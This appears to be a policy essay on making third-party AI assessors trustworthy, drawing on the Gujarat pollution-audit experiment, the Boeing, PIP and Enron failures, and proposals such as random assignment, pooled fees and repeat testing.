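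Recalls could be easier for AI than for cars. NHTSA has to wait for drivers to bring in their vehicles, and some never do, whereas the maker of the customer-service agent can replace a faulty version for every shop in an afternoon. The exception is a model whose weights the developer has published, because thousands of people may have copies on their own computers and no regulator can get those back. A check before release therefore matters more for such a model than for a product its maker can switch off.

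## Whether the assessor can be trusted

The company that sells the customer-service agent would normally choose its own assessor, agree a price and decide whether to hire the same firm again the next year. The assessor would still count as a third party, but it would know that it might lose the client if it wrote a negative report.

### When the client chooses and pays

Lenient assessors can win business even if every assessor is honest. Suppose three firms test AI agents and, because their methods differ, the first passes 90% of agents, the second 70% and the third 50%. Companies that want a certificate will soon learn that the first firm's test is the easiest to pass. The stricter firms then have to relax their methods or lose clients.

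Using software doesn't remove the pressure on an assessor to please the client. An automated audit can report every result accurately and still be too easy to pass, because someone chose the attacks, the number of attempts, the judging model and the pass mark. The assessor could leave out the newest attacks, and a shop owner would probably not notice. In a full conformity assessment, the same assessor could accept an inadequate technical file. That would be harder to expose, because a second firm can rerun 2,000 attacks much more easily than it can prove that a file was inadequate.

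*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* (Zeltser) compares AIUC-1 with credit ratings. Companies pay the agencies that rate them, and this contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Two studies cited in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) fit this account. In one, an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

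These are only correlations. To get better evidence on whether payment affects what auditors report, someone has to change how a randomly chosen group of companies pays for its audits.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, certain highly polluting factories there had been required to hire outside auditors, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, while the other 240 went on hiring and paying their own auditors.

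The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), which was enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were close to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

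Audit reports under the old system were largely worthless. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably never took the measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but when engineers repeated the measurements, only 41% did. Auditors also put 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the engineers found 19% in that range.

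Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly one reading in 20. Plants also reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

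Gujarat's regulator already recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. These safeguards had not stopped the false reports, which is a good reason to doubt that accreditation or rotation is enough on its own.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors could still win work by being known as lenient. A randomly assigned auditor who was paid too little couldn't afford to do the job. There is some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year.

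Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. A pollution reading has a right answer that a second engineer can check ten days later. The share of hostile emails that trick an agent is similar enough for the findings to apply, as long as nobody has changed the agent between checks. Whether a company's training data is suitable is much more a matter of opinion, so two careful assessors might disagree.

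Gujarat's regulator could also act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had punished about 10% of the plants by having their water or electricity cut off. Honest reports would probably have less effect if they went to a body that couldn't punish anyone.

### Failures at Boeing, PIP and Enron

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials responsible for the aircraft didn't know.

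The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, who acted on its behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. In 2020, a US House committee reported the results of Boeing's 2016 survey of these employees. Of those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Congress then passed a law that gave the FAA more say over who does this work and made it illegal for managers to interfere.

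Delegation was one cause of the crashes, along with poor design and gaps in pilots' training. The case shows that a regulator with the final say can still approve a dangerous product if it gets its information from people whose careers depend on the maker. AI evaluators who work inside a developer's offices therefore need an outside employer and a way to report pressure.

**PIP breast implants.** The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified that the implants met safety rules. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports TÜV Rheinland's defence that it had to inspect the manufacturing process and had never been responsible for checking the implants themselves. PIP's staff knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the industrial gel.

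A French appeals court thought that TÜV could have caught the fraud. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the judges ruled TÜV should have noticed how little gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier for the number of implants it made. An inspector could have found this by comparing purchase and production records, without cutting open any implants.

Courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. The last two results in the table come from the company's own accounts, *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) and a later statement on the German cases (TÜV Rheinland, 2023).

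| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | French lower court | TÜV is liable and must pay millions of euros |
| July 2015 | French appeals court | TÜV isn't liable, and hundreds of women must return their damages |
| February 2017 | EU Court of Justice | Notified bodies have no general duty to examine devices or make surprise visits, but must act on signs that a device breaks the rules |
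| February 2021 | Appeals court in Aix-en-Provence | TÜV must pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women |
| May 2021 | Appeals court in Paris | TÜV isn't liable to many of the claimants, including those who got their implants before September 2006 |
| By November 2023 | German courts | More than 240 decisions dismiss claims against TÜV |

The two French rulings of 2021 conflicted so much that the country's highest court had to consider the matter again in 2023, as TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) describes. By then, more than a decade after the scandal broke, some women had won money, lost it and started again.

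The EU has since tightened the rules for medical devices. Notified bodies must now visit each maker unannounced at least once every five years, and must test samples. The AI Act's Annex VII provides for periodic audits but doesn't require unannounced visits.

An assessor of the customer-service agent could use the same check that would have exposed PIP. If the company claims that it sends every email to an expensive language model, the bills from the model's developer should match the number of emails. If the bills cover only half the emails, the company may be using a cheaper model for the rest.

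The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, soon after admitting that it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, including consulting. If Andersen had refused to approve the accounts, it would have risked losing both fees.

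We can't be sure that the consulting fees made the difference, since $25 million a year was already a strong reason to keep the client happy. Congress still limited the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit, through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act also set up an inspector of auditors, which decides who may audit public companies, investigates their work and sets fines. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator also supported compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress didn't adopt it, and companies still pay their own auditors.

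AIUC-1 has a mild version of the consulting problem, because AIUC helps companies improve their safeguards before it tests their agents. If the advice was poor, a bad test result would partly reflect on AIUC. The separate auditor reduces this risk, but the client chooses and pays that auditor too.

### Who assesses the AI assessors

AIUC accredits the auditors of its own standard. By contrast, firms that certify companies against ISO 42001 answer to outside accreditation bodies, and the AICPA governs SOC 2 reports. Zeltser therefore thinks calling AIUC-1 a "standard" rests on AIUC's own authority. He also warns that auditors compete for repeat business and promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened the credibility of SOC 2.

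None of this shows that AIUC has accredited a bad auditor, and the firms it has chosen are established ones. But AIUC earns more if more companies get certificates, so it has less reason than a non-profit accreditation body to strike off a lenient auditor. An outside body could take over accrediting the auditors without changing the tests.

The September White House accord is even less specific. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it calls for independent assessment without defining who is qualified, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a large team with full access, another could hire a firm that helped design its safeguards, and both could say they had kept their promise.

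Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments, including AIUC-1 audits. Strict rules on qualifications could bring Schellman more work and keep out cheaper competitors. Her description of the gap is still right, and anyone can check it in a two-page document. Her commercial interest matters more when she recommends accreditation as part of the solution. She also recommends that assessors disclose their business relationships before starting and submit to independent reviews of their work, which would require some time and money from firms like hers.

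Evaluators of frontier models have tried to write stricter rules for themselves. In the September letter on embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum asked that AI companies not own or govern evaluator organisations, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. The forum also has a longer standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 has large gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could follow the rules while hoping for a much better salary from the company under review. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose if a competitor owns them but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. It also lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

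Most of these gaps would be fairly easy to close. For example, the forum could bar evaluators from working for a company for a year after assessing it. It would be much harder to deal with another of Bak-Coleman's objections, that evaluators may soften a report so the company invites them back. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it can't repeat them without the companies' cooperation.

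Some assessors depend less on developers' invitations. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the research group Redwood said that losing official relationships with developers would be a nuisance but wouldn't threaten the organisation's survival. Redwood can therefore criticise developers more freely, though an outsider without access may find fewer problems to report. A legal right of access would help with both the dependence on invitations and the lack of access. The federal discussion draft contains such a right, but it still lets each developer choose its own verifier.

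Government assessors don't need clients, but their superiors can put pressure on them. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes how officials at CAISI, which the government has renamed CAISSI, were asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department and is supposed to be independent. The request suggests that a model's assessment could suffer if the White House wanted the model released quickly or wanted to punish its maker, though it doesn't prove that anyone changed a test result.

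### Building a profession of AI assessors

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set out a British plan for the market in "assurance", a broad term for checking AI systems and telling others how far to trust them. According to the roadmap, the market had 524 companies and was worth about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. The roadmap estimated that this value could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to using AI. Independent third-party firms made up a fairly small part of the market.

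The roadmap started with the assessors' skills. The department planned to bring together professional bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics and describe the skills an assessor needs. It also planned to spend £11 million on new assurance methods. The government that published the plan left office in 2026, so the new government may change it.

A code and a list of skills would help buyers recognise an incompetent assessor. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found existing work fragmented and largely ad hoc. But better training doesn't change who pays the assessor, and many of Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they had to have relevant degrees.

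CDT's *Assessing AI* (2025) puts more weight on assessors' freedom, arguing that they need to work without limits on the scope of their questions or on how they describe their findings. If the maker of the customer-service agent lets an assessor test for rude replies but not for wrongful refunds, even an honest assessor will produce a misleading report.

CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and add other kinds of expertise. It also points to problems that independence can't solve, since experts disagree about which risks matter most and often struggle to build tests that measure what they're meant to. CDT warns that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a company accused of carelessness could point to its certificate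 even if the assessor never examined the part that failed.

### Comparing the remedies

The table lists seven ways to make assessors more trustworthy. The Gujarat evidence applies to three of them together, along with pay for accuracy.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Incompetent assessors | Weak on its own, since certified auditors in Gujarat filed false reports |
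| Random assignment | Companies that shop for a lenient assessor | Strong, as part of the Gujarat package |
| Pooled fees | Assessors who fear losing a client's money | Strong, as part of the Gujarat package |
| Repeat tests by a second body | False or careless results | Strong, as part of the Gujarat package |
| Published scope | Buyers who read too much into a certificate | Little direct evidence, but very cheap |
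| Assessor liability | Careless work | Mixed, since the PIP cases took years and courts disagreed |
| An inspector of auditors | Falling standards across a whole industry | Some, from accounting, without a randomised experiment |

**Repeat tests** by a second body are probably the easiest of these to add to an automated audit. If rerunning the attacks on an agent costs $2,000, checking one audit in five adds an average of $400 to the price of each. The second body should test the same version of the agent and add some attacks of its own, to find out whether the first assessor left out difficult ones. It should compare overall success rates, since the result of any single attack can vary.

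The chance of being caught must be high enough to make lenient audits unprofitable. Suppose an assessor could earn $20,000 in repeat work by being lenient with a client, but would lose $150,000 of future business if a second body found out. If the second body checks 10% of audits and always recognises a lenient one, the expected loss is $15,000, so leniency is still profitable. At 20%, the expected loss rises to $30,000, which exceeds the gain. Generous fees strengthen the deterrent because they increase the future income an assessor would lose if caught.

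**Random assignment and pooled fees** would need a public body or an industry fund. The maker of the customer-service agent would pay a fixed fee into the fund, which would pick an assessor at random from those with the right skills and no ties to the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an organisation that would accredit and fund AI evaluators, because companies now mostly test themselves or choose who tests them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* makes a similar case and adds that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate.

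interface, a European think tank, would have the EU's AI Office and member states support assessors through grants and competitions. Public money would free them from their clients but might expose them to the kind of political pressure reported at CAISSI. A fund with several sources of income and a board that neither the government nor the companies control would be safer.

Random assignment works best with many qualified assessors. Dozens of firms can attack a customer-service agent, but only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier developer, and some have staff who used to work there. If there are only three candidates and two have conflicts, choosing at random does little to ensure independence. For these developers, it may be more practical to have several organisations examine the same company and publish their disagreements, as the AI Evaluator Forum's letter recommends.

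Liability gives assessors a reason to be careful even when nobody repeats their tests. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* warns notified bodies that they may still be liable for missing a maker's fraud if a thorough inspection would have uncovered it. But liability can make assessors timid. *Independent Evaluations*, from the US government agency NTIA, reports one commenter's view that if auditors could be liable for false assurance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. An assessor could safely confirm that the payment code caps refunds at $200, but might refuse to say whether the agent was ready for sale. Liability also has little effect if the assessor has no insurance and few assets.

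**An inspector of auditors** would examine a sample of each firm's work every year. Accounting provides some evidence that this helps. Some countries long kept American inspectors from examining their audit firms. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux used this to compare foreign auditors that could be inspected with those that could not. Auditors that could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries differed in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

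An inspector could also collect results from the whole market. If one firm passed 95% of the agents it tested and similar firms passed 60%, the inspector would have a good reason to rerun some of that firm's tests. The firm might have better clients, and the repeat tests would show whether it did.
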